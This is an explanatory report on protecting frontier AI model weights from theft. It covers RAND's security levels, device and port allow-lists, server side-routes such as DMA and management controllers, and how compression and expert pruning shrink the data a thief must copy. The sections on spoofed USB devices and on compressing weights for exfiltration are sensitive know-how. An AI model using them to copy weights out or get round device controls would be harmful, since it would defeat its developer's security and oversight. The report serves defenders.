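# Controls on the storage devices and data channels that can reach frontier model weights and training data

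## The assets, the attackers and the five security levels

Controls on storage devices and data channels are the rules and mechanisms an AI developer uses to restrict which drives, ports and network links may connect to the systems that hold its models, and how much data may pass through them. Most of these controls are older than the AI industry. Suppose a technician enters a server room to replace a failed part, carrying a portable drive with diagnostic software on it. The servers hold a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The visit is legitimate and the door log records it. Once the drive is plugged in, however, data can move both ways. Part of the model may be copied to the drive and carried out of the building, and anything else on the drive may run on the servers, whether or not the technician knows it is there.

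### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. During training, software periodically saves the weights as checkpoints so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Training data are a separate asset, consisting of the text, code, images and other material from which the model learned.

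A model's weights exist in several copies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, lists five environments that use the weights and need protection: the cluster that trains the model, the research systems on which staff adjust and study it, the servers that run it for the company's own employees, the servers that answer outside customers, and the machines of other organisations that run it on their own premises. Backups add further copies.

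Attackers can also target unplanned copies, such as a temporary copy that a researcher made and forgot, or old checkpoints left on a disk after training ends. RAND treats these as a separate route of attack because the security team may not know that they exist. Its examples come from outside AI, and neither required anyone to break into the main system. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB drive of the airport's security plans in the street.

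A developer can recover a stolen server but not stolen weights, because each copy of the weights works as well as the one it came from. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed for some time. New passwords and encryption keys can protect the next model but not the one already stolen.

Model weights are attractive to steal because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up on the theft of research ideas, Brass-Gershovich,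 Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that stolen weights are usable at once, whereas a stolen training technique has value only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### Data going out, code coming in

Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data from a system. It can happen over a network connection, through a cloud folder or on a drive that someone carries out. Stealing frontier model weights over a low-bandwidth channel is slow, because the models had reached terabytes in size by 2024.

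Malicious code travelling the other way is small, so size is not an obstacle. In 2008 malware called Agent.btz infected the US Department of Defense, and RAND traces it to a USB device that someone found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. The damage was bad enough to lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. The object doesn't have to look like a storage device either. By 2024 anyone could buy an ordinary-looking USB cable for $180 with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer.

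The two dangers call for different defences. Scanning incoming files for malware does not stop an employee from walking out with a clean copy of the weights, and limiting outgoing data leaves the servers open to sabotage. RAND notes that a cheap USB drive that imitates a keyboard can run an attacker's commands but does not necessarily give the attacker a way to get data out. In a longer operation, the dangers combine when code that arrived on a drive prepares data to leave by another route.

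Either may involve an insider, which here means someone who misuses legitimate access or whose access an attacker has taken over. The technician could be the second kind without knowing it. In an alleged case of the first kind, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The charge is unproven, and an audio recorder cannot copy a model, but if the account is right, someone entitled to be on the premises brought in an unauthorised device. People familiar with the company also told The Indian Express that staff had complained for years about how widely information circulated inside it. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed those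 defences working.

### What encryption and access control leave open

Encryption scrambles data so that a copy is useless without the key. It would have made the drive on the street near Heathrow harmless. On ordinary hardware, however, model weights must be decrypted before the processors can use them. An attacker with physical access to the machine may install something that captures a key when a legitimate user enters it, or that reads the data after it is decrypted. RAND therefore concludes that encryption alone does not stop such an attacker. Confidential computing, which keeps data inside a protected zone of the hardware even during use, should reduce this risk. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production, and the versions for AI chips lacked protection against physical attack.

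Access control determines which people and accounts may read or change a file. It is weak against insiders because their accounts are valid. Someone allowed to read the weights directly can also copy them, and the system will log the copying as permitted activity.

Controls on devices and channels are particularly valuable against insiders because they restrict the path data takes, regardless of who is using it or which file is being moved. A disabled port blocks the chief scientist's drive just as it blocks an intruder's. An output cap, which limits how much data may leave in a given time, slows an authorised account as much as a hijacked one.

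These controls also have a gap, because they let through anything that fits the permitted path. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes, so it can pass through channels that would take years to carry a whole model. Many experts told RAND that nobody could leak full weights through a computer's stray electrical or acoustic signals, because such signals carry so little data. A key might be small enough to leak this way, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key. Keys therefore need protection beyond the cap. An approved drive also still works in the wrong hands, so access control has to prevent its misuse. Rules about ports can't stop a customer from using a model's ordinary answers to train an imitation of it.

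### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

How strict these controls need to be depends on who the attacker is. RAND collected 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, and sorted them into nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. It included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if several experts attested to uses that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely.

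Experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. The score was the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. A security measure generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters. Eight vectors were out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so some measures make sense only against states.

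Each security level (SL) answers one class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues carried the definitions over unchanged in 2026, though they call the levels WSL1 to WSL5 when they apply to weights:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, up to the equivalent of one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, up to one capable person with several weeks and $10,000.
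- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates, up to ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, as well as insiders, who have less money and skill but start with real access.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, up to 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and the help of a state.
- SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, up to 1,000 specialists with years of time and $1 billion.

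The wording weakens at the top level from "can likely" to "could plausibly be claimed to", out of deliberate caution about what anyone can promise against such an opponent. The boundary between SL2 and SL3 matters more for drives and ports, because SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that wants protection against a dishonest technician therefore needs at least SL3.

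The levels are cumulative. The table lists the rules from RAND's benchmarks that cover devices and channels. Several of the figures are examples, not fixed thresholds.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where weights may be | Servers only, never laptops | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Protected setups, physically separate from other systems | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof hardware that cannot output the weights |
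| Devices and ports | Staff training never to plug in untrusted devices or cables | USB ports off for non-approved devices, enforced by software | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the setup; USB ports removed or sealed | Ports, antennas and similar parts removed or disabled in hardware |
| Searches and tests | Prevention of stray copies, or regular searches for them | Sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, e.g. monthly | Trial exfiltration by software and by staff | Close inspection of all devices on the isolated network, e.g. weekly |
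| Data leaving | No unencrypted weights over public channels | Interfaces that resist copying; for freer access, an output cap (e.g. under 1% of the weights' size a year) or an isolated network | Hardware cap on all continuous output, e.g. 5% of the weights' size a year | Rare, with several approvers; at most 50GB a month from the isolated network by all routes |

### How far the levels can be trusted

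These levels rest on judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts (its conclusion says 31), including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and revised the benchmarks with them over several rounds. It did not measure whether organisations that follow a given rule lose less data than others. RAND found real cases of the great majority of the attack vectors in the literature, so there is much stronger evidence that these attacks happen than that a particular set of rules stops them.

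One reason to rely on expert opinion is that a count of known incidents would make the strongest attackers look weaker than they are. Many of the national security experts said that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they split over the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already suffice against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. There was also what RAND calls a heated debate over how effective output caps are and how much they hinder legitimate work. RAND presents the benchmarks as a starting point, not a compliance standard. That caveat is easily lost when developers' published safety policies promise security in proportion to a model's abilities.

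The scores are also dated, because they describe what attackers could do in 2024. The classes are defined by people, time and money, so if AI tools let a small team do the work of a larger one, an attacker with the second class's budget of $10,000 can do more than the scores reflect. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo expects AI models to increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources.

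RAND's scope is also narrow, covering only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It left out training data, partly because developers often gather or buy them from public sources or commercial suppliers and so have less exclusive control over them. It also left out the integrity of the model, so it treats incoming malicious code as a step towards theft rather than as sabotage. An organisation could therefore meet every rule in the table and still have given little thought to someone tampering with its data.

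RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the top level, was not currently possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the equipment it required did not exist, including tamperproof modules that could run a large model without releasing its weights. Nevo, the study's lead author, wrote in 2025 that the United States was still years away, and that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined operation by a leading state. The SL5 Task Force published a draft standard for the level in March 2026.

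## How the size of a model limits what can carry it

RAND expresses several of its limits as a fraction of the size of the weights. It also assumes that large models are easier to guard, because it is harder to copy that much data unnoticed. How much this helps depends on what the thief uses to move the data. The size itself follows from two numbers:

stored bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

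A model's parameters are its individual weights, and the number of bits per parameter determines how precisely the file records each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits.

Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, but anyone can check the formula against an open-weight model, whose files are free to download. One of the largest is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits each, they would fill 1.4 TB, but the actual files take up 1.56 TB (Willison 2026). The files are larger because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors, and because some parts of the model, such as its attention layers, stay at 16 bits, according to QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, the page of a compressed copy. Moonshot released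 the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it also has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so its files should be about as large if Moonshot stored them the same way.

A model with more parameters does not always take up more storage. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, which take up 3.6 TB. Kimi K3 has one and a half times as many parameters but takes up less than half the space. RAND expected frontier models to grow substantially, but a developer that relies on this growth for protection can lose it by storing the weights at a lower precision, which it may do just to make the model cheaper to run.

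### Transfer times

How long a copy takes is equally simple:

transfer time = size ÷ rate

Drive makers quote speeds in bytes per second and network engineers quote them in bits per second, so comparing them requires multiplying the drive's figure by eight. The table assumes that each carrier runs at full speed throughout, so real transfers would take longer.

| Carrier | Rate | 500 GB | 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
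| Fast portable drive | 1 GB/s | 8 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Office network link | 1 Gbit/s | 67 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| microSD memory card | 120 MB/s | 69 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Very slow channel | 100 bit/s | about 1,270 years | about 5,070 years |

The memory card's rate is the transfer speed given in Walmart's shop listing, *SanDisk 2TB Extreme microSDXC UHS-I Memory Card*. The 100 bit/s in the last row is roughly the fastest a person can read, by RAND's estimate. It represents someone who can see a protected system's output but cannot connect anything to the system. The portable drive is 80 million times as fast, a gap so wide that whether a model is 500 GB or 2 TB makes little difference for either the drive or the reader.

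### What fits in a pocket

A microSD card measures 15 by 11 millimetres and is about a millimetre thick. In 2017 the largest held 400 GB and cost $250 (Fortune, 2017); ten years earlier, 8 GB had been an impressive capacity. By November 2025 a 2 TB card cost about $170, according to TechRadar's *The largest microSD cards you can buy right now*. All of Kimi K3 fits on one, with over 400 GB to spare. No Film School's *It Sure Sounds Like SanDisk's World's First 8TB SD Cards* (2026) reported that 4 TB microSD cards and 8 TB full-size SD cards were expected but not yet in shops in July 2026.

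Drives made for servers hold far more. In May 2026 the memory maker Micron began shipping a 245 TB solid-state drive, which Micron's *Redefining rack-scale density with breakthrough energy efficiency versus hard drives* (2026) calls the largest on the market. It can hold 157 copies of Kimi K3. HotHardware points out that Kioxia had already shipped a drive of the same capacity. Kioxia offers its drive in the 2.5-inch format, about 10 by 7 centimetres. Drives like these are normal equipment in a data centre, so someone carrying one through the building would appear to be doing their job.

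Size therefore protects a model's weights well against slow channels but hardly at all against a drive that fits in a pocket. At most, it makes copying to the drive take longer, 26 minutes for Kimi K3 at 1 GB/s, which gives monitoring software some time to react. Anthropic's statement that it can turn the size of its weights into a security advantage refers to limits on outgoing network traffic. Brown and colleagues likewise model a thief who has broken into the server over the network, and they assume there is no insider with physical access who could copy the weights to a USB drive.

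### Effective size

Even when the available channels are slow, a model's stored size overstates its protection, because a thief may not need all of the data. The protection depends on the effective size, which is the smallest amount of data that would still give the thief a useful model. RAND mentions two ways to shrink it. Copies at 4 bits per parameter still perform decently, and a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model (described below) might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together these would reduce a 16-bit model to a sixteenth of its size. RAND thinks people will probably find further savings, so it advises developers to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the size in memory, and preferably less. RAND chose this figure as a safety margin and did not measure it, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check.

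The simplest way to shrink a model is to lower its precision by rounding each parameter to one of fewer possible values. Moonshot already trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits, so a thief can't shrink it by going from 16 bits to 4, but can still go below 4. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that makes compressed models, lists a 2-bit copy of 861 GB with a "top-1 accuracy" of about 90% and a 1-bit copy of 594 GB with about 79%. Top-1 accuracy normally means how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the original's. It is an indirect measure of ability, since two models can word an answer differently and both be right.

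Tests of ability are more informative. Unsloth reports that a 1-bit copy of another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 54.0% on the programming test DeepSWE v1.1. Moonshot's comparison table, which QuantTrio reproduces, lists the full Claude Opus 4.8 at 59.0% on the same version. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, an individual's upload, compresses Kimi K3 itself further, to 330 GB, or 21% of its original size. It matches the full model on the programming test HumanEval (94.5%) and on school mathematics (95%), and scores somewhat lower on general knowledge (79.5% against 85%) and competition mathematics (92.5% against 96%).

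There are two reasons to be cautious about that last copy. It uses 0.94 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter separately takes at least one bit, so the uploader must have done something else as well, and has not yet published the method. HumanEval and the school mathematics test are also easy for a model of this class, so a copy could do well on both and still fail at the long, difficult tasks that make a frontier model worth stealing.

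### Partial copies

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of these layers and uses 16 at a time. The experts make up 92.7% of the model's weights, according to another upload titled *Kimi K3 GGUF*. A thief who left three quarters of the experts behind would have to move only about 30% of the data.

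The question is which experts the model can do without. A method called REAP, introduced in *REAP the Experts* (2025), runs the model on sample text and gives each expert *j* a score:

score of expert *j* = average of (router's weight for *j* × size of *j*'s output), over the tokens sent to *j*

Pruning deletes the experts with the lowest scores, along with their entries in the router. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the pruned model keeps its architecture and needs no retraining. The main alternative is to merge similar experts, but *REAP the Experts* argues that merging removes the router's control over each individual expert and causes errors that deletion avoids. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares the two approaches with 25% and 50% of the experts removed and favors pruning. Pruning is convenient for a thief, who can delete experts by not copying them.

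Results depend heavily on which experts a method removes. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) reports tests with half the experts removed. With REAP, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 57.3 on four mathematics tests, while with an older method, EASY-EP, it averaged about 42. The smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 4.7 on two such tests with EASY-EP, which means it could barely do mathematics any more.

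The sample text used to choose which experts to keep also affects what a smaller copy can do. *Kimi K3 REAP640 IQ1 S GGUF* starts from Unsloth's 1-bit copy and keeps 640 of the 896 experts, based on scores from English text and code alone. At 441 GB, it still solves real programming tasks from the test set SWE-Lancer, according to its maker. The maker deliberately gave up Chinese, Japanese and other languages, which the deleted experts handled. A model's effective size therefore depends on which abilities someone wants. Someone who wants only one, such as writing attack code, may need less data than someone who wants the whole product.

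None of these experiments kept as few as a quarter of the experts, so RAND's 25% is still a guess. It is a reasonable guess for a defender to plan around, because a thief might want the model for only a narrow purpose.

### Compression made for theft

Ordinary compressed models have to run fast, which limits how far anyone can shrink them. A thief can shrink a model further because they can spend days unpacking and repairing it after the theft. Brown and colleagues designed a method for this situation. It splits the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, so that only the entry's number needs to be sent. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. After unpacking, the thief trains the damaged model briefly on public text.

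They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then gave it repair training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what the original had seen. The
 compressed model scored 54.9% on the general knowledge test MMLU, against 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the repair training.

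The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The larger Qwen2-7B did worse: its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, and even at 3 bits it lost five points and did no better than with a standard method. But it had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison is not quite fair. The paper also reports 160-fold compression of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but this figure is based on how closely the unpacked numbers match the originals. Brown and colleagues did not run full ability tests on that model. Their abstract claims 16- to 100-fold compression with minimal loss, but the ability tests support only the bottom of that range, and only on a very small model.

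A developer can do little to the weights to prevent compression. The same researchers trained a model to resist it, and the model became only 3 to 10% harder to compress. However, a thief has to compress the weights before taking them out, probably on the victim's own machines, and the extra computation might reveal the theft. A thief with a 2 TB card would not need to compress anything and so would avoid that risk.

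### Is a tenfold discount enough?

For Kimi K3, a tenfold discount gives an effective size of 156 GB. The smallest of the public copies described above is 330 GB, about a fifth of the original and twice the discounted size, so RAND's margin still holds. Had Moonshot stored the model at 16 bits, it would take up 5.6 TB, and the discounted size would be 560 GB, well above the size of the 330 GB copy. The same discount therefore gives less protection when weights are stored at higher precision. A developer that stores its weights at 16 bits should first convert the model's size to its 4-bit equivalent and then apply a further margin.

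I would not read much comfort into the factor of two.

The people who made these copies wanted to run the model on their own computers, not to steal it. The 330 GB version was 44% smaller than the smallest one published before it.

Some models are small to begin with. One with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits and can be copied to a fast drive in under 15 seconds. The 1.5-billion-parameter model from the compression experiment shrinks to about 216 MB, which could be sent out even through a 100 bit/s channel in 200 days. Nobody considers that model dangerous, but RAND warns that if much smaller models gain abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, limiting the output rate may no longer be a workable defence.

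### The hundredth-of-the-weights rule

At SL5, RAND applies the same reasoning to storage media. Anything that carries data out of the isolated network should be encrypted, easy to destroy and too small to be of much use to a thief, holding at most a hundredth of the full weights. RAND suggests optical discs. The table shows which common discs would meet this size limit, first by stored size and then by effective size.

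| Weights | Size | Most a disc may hold | CD (0.7 GB) | DVD (4.7 GB) | Blu-ray (25 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model, as stored | 1 TB | 10 GB | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 1 TB model, tenfold discount | 100 GB | 1 GB | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Kimi K3, as stored | 1.56 TB | 15.6 GB | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Kimi K3, smallest copy above | 330 GB | 3.3 GB | Passes | Fails | Fails |
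| Kimi K3, if stored at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 56 GB | Passes | Passes | Passes |

By stored size, a DVD is acceptable for a 1 TB model and a standard Blu-ray disc is not. The last row shows the weakness of using stored size, because a disc five times larger would be acceptable for the same model if its developer stored it less efficiently. RAND words the rule in terms of the full weights and does not apply its own tenfold discount here. With the discount, only a CD would be acceptable.

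The choice of a hundredth is also a judgement. RAND considers it unclear whether 1% of a model's weights is useful to anyone, and says this could change. If 1% is not useful, losing one disc does little harm. But 22 DVDs would hold the 100 GB effective size of a 1 TB model, and without their cases they would fit in a coat pocket. Even under SL5's monthly cap of 50 GB, the same 100 GB could leave in two months.

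The rule also covers only media that the developer hands out. A 2 TB memory card brought in from outside holds 200 times the limit for a 1 TB model, and RAND expects that it may become harder to make sure people entering a protected room are not carrying digital devices.

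## Allowing only approved devices to connect

A memory card can do no harm until a computer accepts it, so organisations usually give the computer an allow-list, a list of permitted devices, and have it block all others. This can help stop data from leaving and malicious code from entering. An ordinary allow-list, however, relies on what a device reports about itself.

### What happens at the port

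When someone plugs in a USB device, the computer supplies power and requests a description. The device sends a maker number, a product number and, in many cases, a serial number. It also lists one or more interfaces, each with a class code for its function, such as 08 for storage or 03 for keyboards and mice. If the operating system has a device policy, it checks the description against that policy to decide whether to load a driver (the software through which programs use the device). Many computers have no such policy and load a driver for almost any device.

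The computer exchanges data with a device before accepting or refusing it. A flaw in the software that reads the device's description could therefore expose the computer to a hostile device that the policy would have refused.

On Linux, a free program called USBGuard can enforce the policy. According to USBGuard's *Rule Language*, the program checks its rules in order and applies the first one that matches. That rule can allow the device, block it (leaving it attached but unusable), or reject it (removing it from the system). If no rule matches, the program blocks the device until a user decides. This suits a laptop, where a pop-up window can ask the owner, but on a server that holds model weights it could leave the decision to the wrong person. Such a server's rule list should therefore end with a rule that rejects all other devices.

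In plain words, the rules for a server that technicians service with a company-issued drive might be:

1. Allow the company's model of keyboard in one particular port, provided it has only a keyboard interface.
2. Allow the drive with this maker, product and serial number, provided it has only a storage interface.
3. Reject everything else.

The table runs three devices through them.

| Device | What it reports | Rule that matches | Result |
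|---|---|---|---|
| The company-issued drive | Correct maker, product and serial number; storage only | 2 | The storage driver loads |
| The technician's own drive, of the same model | Correct maker and product, different serial number; storage only | 3 | Refused |
| A lookalike with a hidden keyboard | Correct maker, product and serial number; storage and keyboard | 3 | Refused |

A rule that checked only the model would have let in the technician's own drive. The words "only a storage interface" block the lookalike, so its hidden keyboard cannot type commands. The Arch Linux manual page *usbguard-rules.conf* gives a looser rule that allows any device whose single interface is storage. This also blocks the hidden keyboard, but it lets in every ordinary flash drive, so it does little to stop someone who wants to carry data away.

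The first rule specifies a port because many keyboards have no serial number. ManKier's *usbguard* explains that the program ties such devices to one port by default, since the genuine device will occupy that port most of the time. To connect an impostor there, an attacker would have to unplug the genuine device first, which somebody might notice.

### Stricter versions of the list

Some organisations let computers read from a connected drive but not write to it. Technicians can then load a repair tool but can't copy files onto the drive. This protects the weights from theft by this route but doesn't stop malicious code on the drive, so staff still need to check its contents.

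Another version accepts only encrypted drives. If the drive's user chooses the password, encryption protects the data if the drive is lost, as it would have done for the Heathrow drive, but doesn't stop the user from reading the data elsewhere. Encryption helps more if the organisation's own computers hold the key and keep it hidden from everyone, because a drive that someone takes home is then unreadable.

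Per-user approval ties a drive to a named person, and often to a particular task or period. An intruder who finds an approved drive also needs that person's account to use it. If investigators find an unexplained copy in the logs, the approval gives them a name to start from.

None of these versions can prove a device's identity, because anyone who knows an approved drive's numbers can program another device to send the same ones. Device certificates address this with cryptography. The device holds a secret key in a protected chip and a certificate for the matching public key, signed by an authority that the organisation trusts. The computer sends a random number, the device signs it with the secret key, and the computer checks the signature, which someone who has only copied the serial number cannot produce.

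Ordinary flash drives have no such key, so certificates are more common on networks. RAND's SL3 includes 802.1X, a network standard that blocks normal traffic through a network socket until the machine at the other end has authenticated itself. The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. It requires each accelerator that handles the weights to prove its identity with a key anchored in its hardware before it connects to anything. The accelerator must also be able to send a signed record of the firmware, or built-in software, that it started with, since a genuine chip with altered firmware may be as dangerous as a fake one.

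### What the list cannot catch

If the lookalike in the table had left out the keyboard and reported only storage, it would have matched the second rule. The Arch Linux manual page shows how to add more conditions, including the port and a hash, which is a short code the program calculates from the device's description. These conditions make a device harder to imitate. But the hash reflects only what the device reports about itself, so a device with different hardware and an identical description would produce the same hash.

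Malicious firmware is harder to deal with, because it may be on a device that the organisation approved. An attacker can alter a drive's firmware without changing its serial number, so the drive can still pass the check. It can then, for example, give the computer a different file from the one that staff scanned. The allow-list is therefore reliable only if nobody has tampered with the approved drives, which is why it matters where they come from.

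A third weakness is that the list is a file or setting that an administrator can add to, as can an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account. RAND's SL3 measures would help if the organisation treats its device policy like other sensitive code. Under these measures, at least two people must approve each change, and software frequently compares the systems in use with a protected reference copy. That comparison would reveal an unexplained addition to the list, though possibly after somebody had already used it to connect a device.

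An allow-list does not stop an approved person from copying the weights onto an approved drive. It can limit the damage if it also restricts drive capacity. A drive for diagnostic software rarely needs more than a few gigabytes, which is far too little to hold a model the size of Kimi K3. Beyond that, the organisation has to rely on having a second person present, logging what staff copy, and using access controls to keep the weights out of reach of whoever is using the drive.

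### Other ways into a server

Most advice on removable media has office computers in mind. Servers have further routes that a USB allow-list may miss altogether.

The most obvious example is hot-swap drives, which sit in bays at the front of many servers so that staff can replace a failed drive without switching the machine off. These drives use storage connections other than USB, so a program like the one above does not check them. Someone could copy data to a new drive in an empty bay, or remove an existing drive that may already hold part of a checkpoint. Locking the bays and encrypting everything the server stores both help. The operating system can also refuse drives whose serial numbers are not in the inventory, although, as noted above, a device may report a false number.

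Some high-speed connections give a device direct memory access (DMA), which lets it read and write the computer's memory without going through the main processor. Thunderbolt ports and the expansion slots inside a server can do this, and many fast drives use the same type of connection as those slots. File permissions don't prevent this, because the device isn't opening files. Modern computers have a hardware unit that confines each device to its assigned memory if staff have switched the unit on and configured it correctly.

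Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to provide a second barrier. It must block the rest of the server from accessing memory that holds sensitive data, by DMA or any other means, and even someone with full control of the server must not be able to override this. A rogue device that reached the server's main memory would then still be unable to access the decrypted weights. Commercial chips do not yet meet this requirement. According to the draft, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected zone in the server's CPU.

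The third route doesn't require physical access to the server. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely, even when its operating system has crashed. Many BMCs can mount a virtual disc, which makes a file on an administrator's computer appear to the server as a disc in a drive. The server may be able to start from this disc instead of its usual operating system, in which case the usual allow-list doesn't run. Sealing the USB ports doesn't block this route, because the controller is connected inside the machine.

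Organisations can turn off virtual discs where they don't need them, and should restrict who can reach the controllers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive class, isolating it where possible, and vetting firmware suppliers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes threats to these controllers among those facing AI data centres.

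### From settings to glue

As RAND's security levels rise, control of the ports moves from people to software, and then out of software. SL2 relies on training people, while SL3 has software turn the ports off for non-approved devices. To show why instructions are not enough, RAND cites the millions of emails that were meant for US military addresses (.mil) but went to Mali's domain (.ml), though most of the senders presumably knew the right address.

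SL4 requires staff to remove the machines' USB ports or fill them with epoxy. They must also remove cameras, speakers, audio boards, Wi-Fi modules and antennas, and turn off autorun, which starts a program as soon as someone inserts a drive. RAND considers these changes worthwhile even when the room contains nothing the machine could communicate with, because they also hinder an intruder who gets physical access.

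At SL5, on the completely isolated network, a software setting is no longer enough for any of these parts. The draft standard has a similar rule for what it calls Red Zones, the hardened areas where staff may process or store protected information. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment there. All equipment must use cables, and any wireless parts it came with must be physically removed or disabled.

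A remote attacker may be able to change a setting but cannot undo a physical change, such as glue in a port. Physical changes also protect against honest mistakes, such as a software update that restores the factory settings. They are less effective against someone with physical access to the server, tools and enough time, since there are usually connectors inside the case. Glue in the USB ports also does not protect the drive bays, the network sockets or the BMC.

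Sealing the ports slows repairs. A technician facing a crashed server would often plug in a keyboard and a drive with diagnostic software. With the ports sealed, the technician has to work through the management network or take the machine out of service. Working through the network increases reliance on the baseboard management controller (BMC), so an organisation that glues its ports shut without securing its controllers may only have moved the risk from the ports to the controllers.

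At SL5 the rule applies even in an emergency. RAND gives the example of a critical production failure on the isolated network, where staff may not connect an external device to find the fault even if the system stays down. The downtime is expensive for a company that needs its cluster running day and night. Repairs by outside technicians also require more staff. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and someone from the highest of five clearance tiers must continuously escort a vendor's engineer. One repair may therefore occupy two senior members of staff besides the engineer. Measures that greatly reduce productivity were the most controversial among the experts RAND consulted on the upper two levels.

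The draft standard caps the data that may leave a weight enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems have direct access to the weights, and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. At least one machine in each enclave therefore needs a port or bay that accepts a drive, but the March 2026 version has no control on the use of media. That version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on existing government baselines. It is probably sensible to seal the ports and bays on all but one machine in each enclave and guard that machine closely.

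### The US military's experience

After the Agent.btz infection of 2008, the US Department of Defense tried both a ban and an allow-list on a very large scale. Agent.btz was a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. It spread from removable drives to computers and from there to other drives, according to the security company Lumifi. Depending on its configuration, it could also search computers for data and open a hidden connection to a remote server.

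William J. Lynn, then Deputy Defense Secretary, made the case public in August 2010. In an article that Associated Press (2010) quoted, he wrote that the code had spread undetected on classified and unclassified systems and called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. According to CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack United States DoD*, Lynn said the code reached the classified network when someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data there from the unclassified network. Until then, Lynn said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". The worm needed no connection between the two networks. Stuxnet also reached Iran's isolated nuclear equipment without a network connection.

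In this account, whoever carried the worm across may have been doing ordinary work, unaware that anything was wrong. Defense One's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) describes the worm as relatively unsophisticated, and Lynn said that this was the point.

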